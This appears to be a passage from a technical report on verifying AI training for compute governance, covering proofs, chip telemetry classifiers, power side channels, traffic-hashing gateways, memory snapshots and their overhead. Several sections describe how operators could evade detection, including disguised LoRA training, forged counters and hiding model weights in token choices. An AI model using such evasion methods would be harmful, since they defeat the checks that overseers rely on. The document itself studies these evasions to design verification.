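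The proof also needs a lot of memory, because it has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB chip only because the system works through the layers one at a time. Many of these proofs also need exact arithmetic with numbers up to 256 bits long, while AI chips are fast at arithmetic with short, approximate numbers.

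If the factor of a thousand also held for large runs, proving every step of a run on 1,000 chips would take a million chips for as long as the training lasted. The operator could prove only the steps that the verifier picked afterwards, but proving one step in a thousand would still take as much computing as the whole run. Repeating those steps would need only 0.1% as much. For LoRA training, AFTune's records added only 13% to 17% to the training time, although they give statistical confidence, not proof.

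Proofs of a model's answers are getting faster. The survey reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion weights. Attestable has since claimed 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100, but in a company blog post that has not been peer reviewed. Neither figure covers training, which also requires calculating corrections to the weights and applying them.

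A more limited proof might be useful sooner. One system in the survey, zkLLMPoT, proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by the auditor. The computation required does not depend on how long the training took, and for a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts the system covers took 131 seconds on one A100. Such a proof doesn't show how the weights were produced, but it could serve as the kind of first test Shavit hopes for, one that takes little computation and lets the verifier repeat training segments only when the result looks suspicious.

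## The case for logging activity and network traffic instead of weights

Weight snapshots and replayable training records both require the operator to keep large amounts of data in case the verifier asks for it. Two other approaches avoid recording the weights. One is to log how each chip behaves, such as how much power it draws and how busy its memory is. These logs are small enough to record continuously. The other is to record what passes through the cables around the chip, without touching the chip itself.

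### What chips already report

Accelerators have built-in counters that data centres use to find faults and idle chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) use nine readings that have been available on NVIDIA chips for several generations: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over the PCIe link.

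NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its monitoring software, lists more detailed counters. They measure how much of the time the tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices) are active, how much the chip uses each number format, and how many bytes it sends over NVLink. The software takes these readings once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Each reading is an average over the interval, so it doesn't show which program caused the activity.

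Operators often record less frequently for their own purposes. According to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*, the tool that exports these readings collects them every 30 seconds by default. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used four weeks of once-a-minute readings from chips in regular use. NVIDIA's monitoring service for whole fleets of machines records a description of each machine once, and again whenever that changes, along with a regular stream of readings, according to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*. An activity log for a verifier would extend an existing practice.

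### The size of the log

Suppose 100,000 chips each log 100 counters every second, at 8 bytes per reading. They produce 80 MB a second, or about 2.5 petabytes (PB) a year. Each chip's share is 25 GB a year, so one copy of an H100's full memory takes up as much space as three years of its activity log.

The table shows how the total changes with the number of readings and the interval. The figures come from simple multiplication for 100,000 chips and leave out timestamps, signatures and compression.

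| What each chip logs | Data per chip | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 readings every 30 seconds | 2.4 bytes/s | 7.6 TB |
| 9 readings every second | 72 bytes/s | 227 TB |
| 100 readings every second | 800 bytes/s | 2.5 PB |
| 100 readings every 0.1 seconds | 8,000 bytes/s | 25 PB |

Even the largest of these logs would take up less than 0.03% of the capacity of the cluster's slow management network.

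Continuous logging avoids the long gaps that random snapshots leave on some chips. Operators also have less reason to object to handing over an activity log, because it contains no weights, training data or code.

### What it costs to read the counters

Rahman and Tajdari found that reading their nine counters once a second did not measurably slow the chip. NVIDIA describes the overhead of its more detailed counters as low but gives no percentage.

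Logging could lose more time than rare snapshots even if the slowdown is too small to notice. If logging slowed the chip by 0.1%, the chip would lose 86 seconds a day, compared with an average of one second a day for a 10-second snapshot every ten days. The advantage of logging is that the chip never has to stop, so the other chips in a synchronous run don't have to wait for it.

Collecting more detailed records slows the chip far more. WAVE, a system that Rahman and Tajdari cite, identifies which kind of model a chip is running from 24 counters recorded separately for each kernel (a small program that runs as one step of a larger job). It collects them with Nsight Compute, a debugging tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. WAVE is right 87% to 93% of the time, but because of this slowdown a verifier could use it only for brief spot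 checks.

The lower-overhead counters also have practical limits. Some chips can't read every counter at once, so the software switches between them and may return zeros if the operator asks for readings too often. The detailed counters also conflict with the tools that engineers use to speed up their programs. NVIDIA recommends pausing the log while such a tool runs, which leaves blank entries for every chip that the monitoring program covers. A verifier would have to decide how many blanks to tolerate. Wassermann and colleagues read similar data through a different NVIDIA interface and saw no conflict with these tools.

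### How well the readings reveal training

To find out what the nine readings reveal, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, including the H100. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each 30-second stretch as training or not training.

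The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. If 100,000 chips in a large data centre were all doing permitted work like that in the experiment, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them at any one time. Because a large training run lasts for weeks, a verifier could wait to see which chips the classifier kept flagging, but some permitted workloads might look like training every time.

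Training is recognisable partly because it involves correcting the weights. For the same amount of text, calculating the corrections takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so training uses about three times as much as inference. Training also follows a regular cycle. The pattern over time matters because a single average can be misleading. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and looked only at how many calculations the chip did for each byte it read from memory. About 35% of the configurations fell within the range for training.

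This limits how far an operator can reduce the log. With one reading every 30 seconds, a 30-second stretch contains only one reading, which can't show a pattern. Rahman and Tajdari leave the question of how slowly a chip can log before the classifier fails to future work, so their accuracy figures apply only to readings taken about once a second.

The researchers also tried to evade the classifier. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip's clock, using less memory, or mixing training steps with inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. Once trained on a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. To test it on new disguises, they retrained it with one family left out at a time. It still detected at least 90% of the disguised training in 15 of the 20 families, but only 43% in the hardest one. For that family, the researchers knew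 how an earlier version of the classifier worked and hid short bursts of LoRA training among long stretches of inference.

That weakness may matter less for rules on the largest runs, because LoRA isn't a normal way to train a large model from scratch. The classifier also did better when training was spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6% of the training in every multi-chip family. But the experiments used at most eight chips in one server, and the disguises used standard software. An operator with thousands of chips and its own low-level code might disguise training better.

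### Forged readings

These results assume that the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that an operator with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The operator could record the readings from a week of permitted inference and submit them again while training a forbidden model.

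To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, signatures that stop the operator from reusing old readings, and a check that the monitoring software itself is unmodified. On-chip snapshots need much the same protections. Logging activity therefore saves space and avoids the pause, but it doesn't solve the security problems that led Baker and colleagues to doubt current chips.

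Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle at a random time and measures how long it takes to answer. The puzzles might involve multiplying large matrices, filling the chip's memory, or doing a long series of calculations that can't be split up. A late answer is some evidence of hidden work, because the chip was probably busy with something else. But the puzzles take up chip time that the log was meant to save, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them use considerable power.

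### Measuring power from outside

A verifier can also measure power with its own equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, an H100 successor with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million measurements a second, while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training, because the chip does little calculation then and draws less power.

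They also tested four disguises. For three of them, a classifier trained on the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, with rates between 48% and 88% depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during the weight update raised the rate to at least 98%.

The disguises reduced the amount of training the chip could do by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the full model. A 30-day run would therefore take between 42 and 98 days. Even an imperfect classifier can slow cheating down this way, because the operator has to keep up the disguise for the whole run.

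The raw traces are much larger than an activity log. Assuming two bytes per measurement, the probe produces 20 MB a second for one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements, but even at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 246 PB a year. Their classifier uses only 30 numbers from each five-second trace. Storing just these numbers, at eight bytes each, would take about 150 TB a year for the same 100,000 chips, but the verifier could not later search the original traces for anything new.

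### Different work with the same readings

The main objection to activity logs is that many different workloads can produce the same readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assesses this problem for power readings by working out how much hidden computing an operator could add to its declared work without using more energy than that work could plausibly explain.

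The energy needed for one calculation isn't fixed. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and the voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter can't see them. The operator can run its declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. As a share of what the machine could do if it ran declared work at full speed, the most it can hide is

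hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + s

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies for one declared calculation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy for one hidden calculation. The term s covers uncertainty about the energy used by fans, idle circuits and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

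As an invented example, suppose declared work uses half the machine's capacity, and each declared calculation takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, while a hidden one takes 0.5. Ignoring s, the operator could hide work equal to half the machine's capacity. A hidden program can also use a shorter number format. The A100 does twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones, so it could do this hidden work in a quarter of the machine's time.

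Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy ranges on A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, because a single program may not be able to reach all the most favourable values at once. But they also built a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and hid at least 0.41 of the capacity, equivalent to 4,100 chips in a cluster of 10,000. The upper limit falls as the verifier knows more, reaching 0.059, or 590 chips out of 10,000, in the most restricted case, where the verifier can, for example, repeat the declared work under the same conditions.

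These results are compatible with those of Gargiulo and Kulp, who used the pattern of power over time to identify the kind of work. Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy and asked how much work it could represent. Their analysis also rests on the assumption that the declared work ran, which the verifier would have to check by other means, such as replay.

Scher and Thiergart likewise expected it to be difficult to classify chip activity from power and similar measurements if the operator is a state. They thought it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect labeled examples. They considered restricting traffic more promising. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough for the text that goes in and out during inference, but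 too slow for the weight corrections that chips exchange in a large training run. This approach needs hardly any recording, but those chips could no longer be used for large permitted runs.

### Hashing the traffic at the cluster's edge

Recording on the cables takes no chip time, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre. It works as follows:

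1. All traffic between the chips and the outside world passes through the gateway. Inspectors make sure that there is no other connection.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't send messages through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size and sends the verifier only the hashes, over a separate optical fibre.
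4. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that the verifier receives nothing else.
5. The operator stores the original data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same traffic.

Some of the overwritten header fields have to be unpredictable for security reasons, and the operator or the verifier could hide messages in them if either chose the values alone. Each therefore commits to a random number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two. Each side can check the other's equipment through optical splitters, so they don't need the mutually trusted processor that on-chip logging requires.

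The verifier doesn't have to check many hashes. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was in total.

The gateway can expose hidden work in two ways. An operator that secretly trains a model usually wants to move the model or its answers out of the data centre, and either would appear in the hashed traffic. Hidden work also uses chip time. If a cluster could produce 200 million tokens a second but its verified traffic contains only 160 million, a fifth of its capacity is unexplained. The operator would have to account for the difference, though it wouldn't prove cheating, because customers don't always keep a cluster fully busy.

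### How much the gateway would store

To estimate the storage needed, Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 H100-generation chips, all answering customers' requests. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 200 million in total. The service sends each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. The chips therefore send out 40 GB a second, or about 1,260 PB a year, and the operator has to store all of it.

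The gateway hashes each packet separately. With one token in each packet and 32 bytes in each hash, the verifier receives 6.4 GB of hashes a second, or about 200 PB a year.

The operator would need 45,000 disks of 28 TB each, which would cost about 22.5 million euros at 500 euros per disk. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At the same price per disk, storing a year of the verifier's hashes would cost about 3.6 million euros, and storing the 2.5 PB activity log would cost about 45,000 euros. These figures cover the disks for one copy, without servers, electricity or spares.

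Cankaya and colleagues call their estimate a pessimistic upper bound because it assumes extremely wasteful storage. A packet can hold up to 1,500 bytes, so it could carry several tokens. The operator could compress the data, or store only the tokens and recreate the formatting when the verifier asks for it. The gateway could also hash many packets together. Cankaya and colleagues expect such changes to reduce storage by several orders of magnitude.

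Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes 18 bits, so three bytes per token would be enough. The operator would then store about 19 PB a year instead of 1,260 PB, if it could recreate the formatting exactly, including identification numbers and timestamps. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce hash storage from 200 PB to 2 PB.

Hashing more data together also protects the operator's customers. If each hash covered a single token in predictable formatting, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible tokens in advance and use the results to read the text. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or hashing many packets together. But the facility has to repeat all the work behind a hash to check it, so very large groups make each check slow, and a facility that produced one hash a month would have to repeat a month of work.

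Hashing needs little equipment. Cankaya and colleagues propose using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after purchase. One hashing circuit can process about 34 gigabits per second. Twelve can process about 410 and would take up roughly 13% of an FPGA that costs about $4,000 or less. The cluster sends out 40 GB, or 320 gigabits, per second, so one such chip could hash all the outgoing traffic, although a working gateway would also need network ports, memory and other parts.

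The estimate is for inference. A cluster used only for training sends out far less text, and most of its external traffic would be incoming training data and perhaps outgoing checkpoints.

### What the gateway can miss

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic in their estimate. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already use FPGA-based taps to record trades, so the components are more mature than the complete gateway. Cankaya's team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

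A more basic limitation is that the gateway records what crosses the cluster's edge, not what the chips compute inside. An operator could bring in data and code for a forbidden run among its customers' requests, train the model and keep it inside the cluster. The gateway would not detect the training directly, but it is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out unnoticed.

The operator could try to hide data in the answers to customers. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, so the operator has some freedom to choose one token over another. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these choices could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that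 the operator manipulates every answer. If the facility could reproduce inference bit for bit, the operator would lose this freedom. Recent work suggests that this is possible when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same.

Much less data can get out in other ways. An operator might fake a chip failure in the middle of an answer and use the point of failure as a signal, but at normal failure rates that would carry only about a thousand bits a day. Some hidden work might still be worthwhile, since the answer to an important question can be very short.

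### Taps between the chips

A verifier could see more of the computation by recording the traffic between chips, which contains the intermediate results of training. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using network taps for this as a second line of defence, and leave the taps' feasibility and security to forthcoming work. Baker and colleagues had already included network taps as one of their six layers of verification. In their proposal, both sides vet the taps, and the verifier checks whether the traffic matches the declared work.

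A tap on the cluster network differs from a gateway mainly in the amount of traffic it sees. One H100 can send 50 GB a second over the cluster network, more than all 100,000 chips together send to the outside world in the gateway estimate. A full copy of that traffic would fill a 28 TB disk in a little over nine minutes, so a tap could normally keep only hashes. One hash per chip per second would take up about 100 TB a year for 100,000 chips.

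Each tap would need about as much hashing capacity as the entire gateway. If every chip had its own $4,000 FPGA, 100,000 FPGAs would cost $400 million, or about 13% of the price of the accelerators at $30,000 each. One FPGA might serve several chips, which would reduce the cost, but the optical parts and circuit boards would add to it. Taps on the cluster network would also miss the traffic over NVLink, which can carry about nine times as much data from each H100 as the cluster network can.

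Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware close to the chip. They say that engineers still have to design suitable taps or find existing devices that would work, and that researchers still need a method for showing, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else.

Hashes make that second problem harder. The operator can't store all the traffic that was hashed, so it would have to repeat the work and reproduce every exchange between chips exactly, including how the software divided the data into packets.

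## How long a snapshot occupies a chip

The pause time d covers stopping the chip, reading and hashing its memory, sending out a copy if the design requires one, and signing the hash. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately, and the speeds of the chip's memory and links set a minimum time for the rest.

### What the memory and the host link allow

An H100 needs at least 24 milliseconds (ms) to read its 80 GB of memory once at NVIDIA's rating of 3.35 TB/s, and at least 1.25 seconds to copy that memory to the host. The copying time assumes that the host link's 128 GB/s rating counts both directions, which leaves 64 GB/s each way. Wccftech supports this assumption by listing the next generation of the link at 256 GB/s and labeling that figure as bidirectional.

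Newer chips have more memory, but their memory is also faster. At NVIDIA's current rating of 19.2 TB/s, Rubin can read its 288 GB in 15 ms. Each GPU in the GB200, from the generation between the two, has 186 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth by NVIDIA's figures, so a full read takes 23 ms.

The time to copy the memory out depends more on how the server connects the chip to its host. Rubin would take about 0.64 seconds if it gets 450 GB/s each way, about half as long as an H100 takes, even though Rubin has 3.6 times as much data to copy. A chip with 288 GB on the 256 GB/s link, which carries 128 GB/s each way, would take 2.25 seconds. These times assume the hardware reaches its full rated speed.

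### Why a hash needs many threads

SHA-256 processes data in order, mixing the first 64 bytes with a fixed starting value, then mixing the result with the next 64 bytes, and so on to the end. Hashing 80 GB takes 1.25 billion of these steps, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. An accelerator is fast because it runs many thousands of threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once, but only one of them could work on this hash. At an assumed one microsecond per step, the hash would take 21 minutes.

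CPUs run a single chain faster, but they are still slow for this purpose. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model that occupies 8.6 GB in its tests, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At that rate, hashing the full memory of an H100 would take four minutes.

A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes over blocks of data, lets the threads share the work:

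1. The chip divides the memory into blocks. With Sentry's default of 8,192 bytes, 80 GB makes 9.8 million blocks.
2. Each thread hashes one block at a time, which takes about 130 steps in sequence instead of 1.25 billion.
3. The threads join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which halves the number of hashes. They repeat this until one hash, the root, remains.

The root depends on every byte of the data, as an ordinary hash does. Joining the pairs adds little work, since 9.8 million pairs of 32-byte hashes come to about 0.6 GB, less than 1% of the memory. In Sentry, each group of up to 512 threads reduces up to 1,024 hashes to one, so three rounds would be enough for a full H100. The root differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same data, so the operator and the verifier must agree on the block size and order as well as the hash function.

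A tree also lets the operator reveal one block without the rest. NVIDIA's *Improve Data Integrity and Security with Accelerated Hash Functions and Merkle Trees* describes the proof, which consists of the neighbouring hash at each level up to the root. The verifier combines these with the block's hash and checks that the result equals the root. A tree over 9.8 million blocks has 24 levels, so the proof is 768 bytes. The verifier could therefore compare a few random blocks with a replay of the training, while the rest of the shard stays with the operator.

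### Lattice hashing

Lattice hashing combines the block hashes by addition instead of with a tree. In Sentry's version, each thread hashes a block together with its position, and the chip treats each 64-byte result as 32 16-bit numbers. It adds up the first numbers of all the results, then the second numbers, and so on, dropping any carry beyond 16 bits. The 32 totals form the hash of the whole.

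When one block changes, the chip can subtract that block's old hash from its running total and add the new one. A Merkle tree would need new hashes at all 24 levels above the block. Subtracting and adding saves little work in full training, which changes nearly all the weights at every step. It would save more in fine-tuning that leaves most layers unchanged, provided the chip kept the running total where the operator could not alter it.

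The order of addition doesn't matter either, so the chip can add the small layers' hashes while it is still working on the large ones. Gan and Ghodsi found that this made hashing layer by layer 5% to 41% faster.

Adding hashes may be easier to cheat than a hash tree, because an operator could prepare many slightly different versions of each false block and search for a combination that gives the right totals. Longer hashes make that search harder, so before using lattice hashing, a verifier would have to establish whether 64 bytes are enough against an operator with a lot of computing power.

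### What Sentry measured

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to check in GPU memory that a downloaded model or dataset is the one its developer signed. Training software typically scatters a model's layers across the memory, so they compared three ways of hashing the layers. The first copies all the layers into one continuous region and hashes that. The second hashes each layer separately and combines the results. The third leaves the layers in place and gives the GPU's threads a table of the layers' addresses.

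Hashing in place was fastest in most settings. It also needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, compared with 8,623 MB when Sentry first copied the layers together. A training run that nearly fills the chip's memory would leave no room for that second copy.

Most of the tests used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion weights. With Merkle trees, hashing in place was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on a CPU. The largest speedup was for SHA-3, which is slow on the CPU. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so its speedup was smaller, at most 30 times on the A6000. In a separate comparison of GPUs, an A100 hashed GPT2-XL in place with SHA-256 up to 52.4 times faster than the CPU.

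Hashing each layer separately was usually slowest, especially for a model with 932 small layers. It might still be worthwhile if a snapshot starts during a weight update, when some layers have new values and others still have the old ones. The verifier could then match each layer's hash to the step before or after the update. For this to work, the chip would have to finish updating its current layer before it froze.

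After hashing, Sentry signs the result on the GPU. Signing took 8.94 ms for a single hash of the model and up to 38.4 ms when the signed record contained a hash for every layer.

These results support Shavit's expectation that the chip's main processor can hash its memory with little overhead, but the tests were easier than a real snapshot. The largest model would fill only about a ninth of an H100's memory, and its extra 54 MB scales to about 500 MB for the full 80 GB. The GPU was also otherwise idle. During a training run, the interrupted program still occupies the processor, and the firmware has to save that program's state before hashing can start.

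Sentry also assumes that its operator is honest. It gets the list of layers from the training software and copies the private signing key into the GPU's memory. An operator trying to hide a model could supply a false list or steal the key. For snapshots, the key would have to stay in a protected part of the chip, which might sign more slowly than the main processor. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that secure enclaves on GPUs could relax the assumption of an honest operator.

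### Adding up the parts

NVIDIA reports that a more recent chip, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, hashes 8 KB inputs at 388 to 891 GB/s with NVIDIA's cuPQC software, depending on the hash function. For the H100, NVIDIA gives speeds only for public-key operations. The table is based on the assumption that the H100 and Rubin could hash at the same rates as the RTX PRO 6000 and sign in the time that Sentry took on the A6000.

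| Minimum time for the whole memory | H100, 80 GB | Rubin, 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Read it once | 24 ms | 15 ms |
| Read and hash it | 90 to 206 ms | 323 to 742 ms |
| Copy it to the host | 1,250 ms | 640 ms |
| Sign the hash | 9 ms | 9 ms |

Hashing takes several times as long as reading, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. The H100 may hash more slowly than the table shows. Gan and Ghodsi note that workstation GPUs have more general-purpose cores than data-centre GPUs such as the A100, and the RTX PRO 6000 may likewise have more than the H100. At half the assumed rate, an H100 would take 0.18 to 0.41 seconds to hash its memory.

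The chip can send data to the host while it hashes. With this overlap, hashing, copying and signing would take about 1.26 seconds in total on an H100 and between 0.65 and 0.75 seconds on Rubin, where hashing could take longer than copying.

The choice of hash function matters if the operator later wants to use a zero-knowledge proof, because some of these proofs work best with special hash functions such as Poseidon2. NVIDIA's chip built a Poseidon2 tree over 4.2 million blocks in 11.5 ms. Each block held 128 numbers, or about 512 bytes, so the rate was about 187 GB/s. At that rate, hashing 80 GB would take 0.43 seconds.

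NVIDIA's hashing library also limits the size of the tree. According to its manual, *cuPQC-Hash*, one tree can have up to 2^24 blocks, or about 17 million. With 8,192-byte blocks, the full memory of an H100 fits in one tree. Rubin's memory would take 35 million blocks of that size, so it would need larger blocks or several trees.

### What existing tools take

General-purpose tools are far slower than these minimums. *CRIUgpu* (2025) tested a system that uses a tool in NVIDIA's driver to save the complete state of a running program. On an H100 that was training GPT-2 XL and using 58 GB of its memory, the tool took about 500 ms to stop the work and 28 seconds to copy the GPU's state to the host. At 64 GB/s, copying 58 GB would take 0.9 seconds, so the tool was about 30 times slower than the link allows.

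Part of the reason is that the tool was designed to remove the program from the GPU entirely, which a snapshot doesn't need to do. Rebuilding the program there later took about another 11 seconds, so the whole interruption would last about 40 seconds. Saving the program's complete state to a hard disk took 89 seconds in total, but the host can write a snapshot to disk after the chip has resumed.

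Even if each snapshot paused it for 40 seconds, a chip working alone would lose only about 0.005% of its time at 0.1 snapshots a day. At one snapshot an hour, it would lose 1.1%, or 0.035% if each pause lasted 1.26 seconds. If a slow processor hashed the whole memory at the CPU's rate, taking four minutes per snapshot, hashing would take up 0.03% of the chip's time at 0.1 snapshots a day and 6.7% at one an hour.

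### Ways to shorten the pause

The table compares several designs for an H100, assuming its weight shard takes 10 GB of the 80 GB memory. The times exclude stopping the chip and signing the hash.

| Design | Data recorded | Minimum pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and copy the whole memory | 80 GB | 1.25 s |
| Hash the whole memory, keep no copy | 80 GB | 90 to 206 ms |
| Hash and copy only the weights | 10 GB | 156 ms |
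| Hash and copy 1,000 random blocks | 8 MB | under 1 ms |
| Duplicate the weights in memory, hash and send them later | 10 GB | 6 ms |
| Hash the whole memory with a dedicated circuit, keep no copy | 80 GB | 24 ms |

Recording only the weights needs less working memory and no new chip hardware, but the record doesn't cover the other 70 GB of memory. An operator could direct the firmware to a harmless model while keeping the real one elsewhere in memory, unless the verifier checked the logged program code.

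Random blocks avoid that problem because the chip can draw them from the whole memory without knowing where the weights are. If a hidden shard takes up an eighth of the memory, about 125 of 1,000 random blocks will come from it. Even a model that takes up 1% of the memory has a 99.996% chance of appearing in at least one block. Each block can hold 4,096 two-byte weights, enough to make an accidental match with another run practically impossible.

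The chip must choose the blocks only after it has frozen the program, and it must record which ones it chose. The operator then has to keep only 8 MB. However, the verifier loses evidence about the other blocks. The operator could change their contents later without causing a mismatch, so it has more freedom to invent a model around the real fragments. A Merkle tree over the whole memory prevents this, but the chip has to hash all 80 GB, and the operator has to keep all the data or be able to reproduce it exactly.

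Copying the weights within the chip's own memory takes about 6 ms, since the chip has to read and write 10 GB at 3.35 TB/s. The chip can then resume training while it sends the copy to the host. This method needs 10 GB of free memory, an eighth of the total. For a chip that works alone, reserving that memory permanently to save 0.15 seconds every ten days would not be worthwhile. It would make more sense if many other chips had to wait during each pause.

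The firmware also has to protect the copy until it is hashed. Hashing the weights before the chip resumes avoids this and adds only 11 to 26 ms at NVIDIA's rates. The operator's own software can then send the data out, because any change would produce a different hash.

*PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that copies a GPU's memory during normal work without reserving space for a full duplicate. CPUs can automatically preserve old data when a program is about to overwrite them, a technique called copy-on-write. GPUs lack this feature, so the system imitates it in software. It stops the GPU for less than a millisecond, then copies the memory while the program continues. Before each operation, it works out which data the operation will change and saves any that it hasn't yet copied.

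On an A100, this reduced the interruption from 7.9 to 0.4 seconds when a running language model with 13 billion weights was moved to another machine. Training is harder because the next update overwrites the whole shard. Sending 10 GB to the host takes 0.16 seconds, so the copy could often finish before the next update if each training step lasts longer than that. Otherwise the system would have to delay the update or find memory for the old weights.

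The system relies mainly on the instructions that start each operation to predict what that operation will change. Its predictions were correct in all the programs that Huang and colleagues tested, but none of those programs was designed to cause wrong predictions. The software also runs on the host, which the operator controls, so a verifier could not trust it to take the hash.

A dedicated hashing circuit would not use the main processor, so the firmware would not have to save the interrupted program's working state. None of the operator's code would run on the circuit. Its size would depend on the required speed. At the 4.25 GB/s that Cankaya and colleagues give for one hashing circuit on an FPGA, 16 circuits could keep up with an H100's host link, while about 790 would be needed to hash its memory in 24 ms. Circuits built into the accelerator could run faster, so fewer would be needed,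 but they would take up silicon that would be idle almost all the time. They would also require a new chip design, whereas the other methods might work with new firmware.

Once hashing takes only a few milliseconds, stopping the chip becomes the longest part of the pause. NVIDIA's driver tool waits for operations already in progress to finish, which took 240 ms for the smallest GPT-2 model in *CRIUgpu* and 500 ms for the largest. Huang and colleagues report a much shorter stop, which suggests that most of this delay is avoidable. AMD's driver can interrupt operations partway through and save their state, which would also shorten the wait, but the snapshot might then contain a partly updated layer.

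## Whether one chip's pause slows the whole training run

A pause of 0.1 seconds to hash an H100's memory, or 1.25 seconds to hash and copy it, is negligible for a chip working alone. But Shavit warns that in synchronous training, all the other chips may have to wait until the pause ends. The time lost then depends mainly on how many chips are in the run and whether their pauses coincide.

### When each chip pauses at its own time

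Suppose that N chips each take f snapshots a day, that each pause lasts d seconds, and that every pause stops the whole run. If no two pauses overlap, the run loses this fraction of its time:

cluster overhead = N × f × d / 86,400

This is N times the formula for a single chip. With 100,000 chips and f = 0.1, the cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. The run loses 1.2% of its time if each pause lasts 0.1 seconds and 14.5% if each lasts 1.25 seconds. Losing 14.5% is equivalent to switching off 14,500 chips, although each chip spends an average of only 0.125 seconds a day on its own snapshots.

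In practice, some pauses overlap. *Noise in the Clouds* (2022), a study of delays in cloud computing, describes the effect when many processes exchange data. Delaying one process slows all the others, but two overlapping delays add only as much time as the longer one.

The simplest way to allow for overlap is to assume one waiting point per training step. Each step takes t seconds, and the chips exchange their results at the end. The step finishes d seconds late if at least one chip pauses during it, however many do. The chance that no chip pauses is exp(−N × f × t / 86,400), so the time added, as a share of normal training time, is

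added time = (d / t) × (1 − exp(−N × f × t / 86,400))

With 10-second steps, 69% of steps contain at least one pause. Pauses of 0.1 seconds add 0.7% to the training time, and pauses of 1.25 seconds add 8.6%.

The table applies both formulas to different sampling rates. Only the product of N and f matters, so the first row could describe 10,000 chips at f = 0.1 or 100,000 chips at f = 0.01.

| Snapshots per day, whole cluster | d = 0.1 s, no overlap | d = 0.1 s, one wait per 10 s | d = 1.25 s, no overlap | d = 1.25 s, one wait per 10 s |
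|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.11% | 1.45% | 1.37% |
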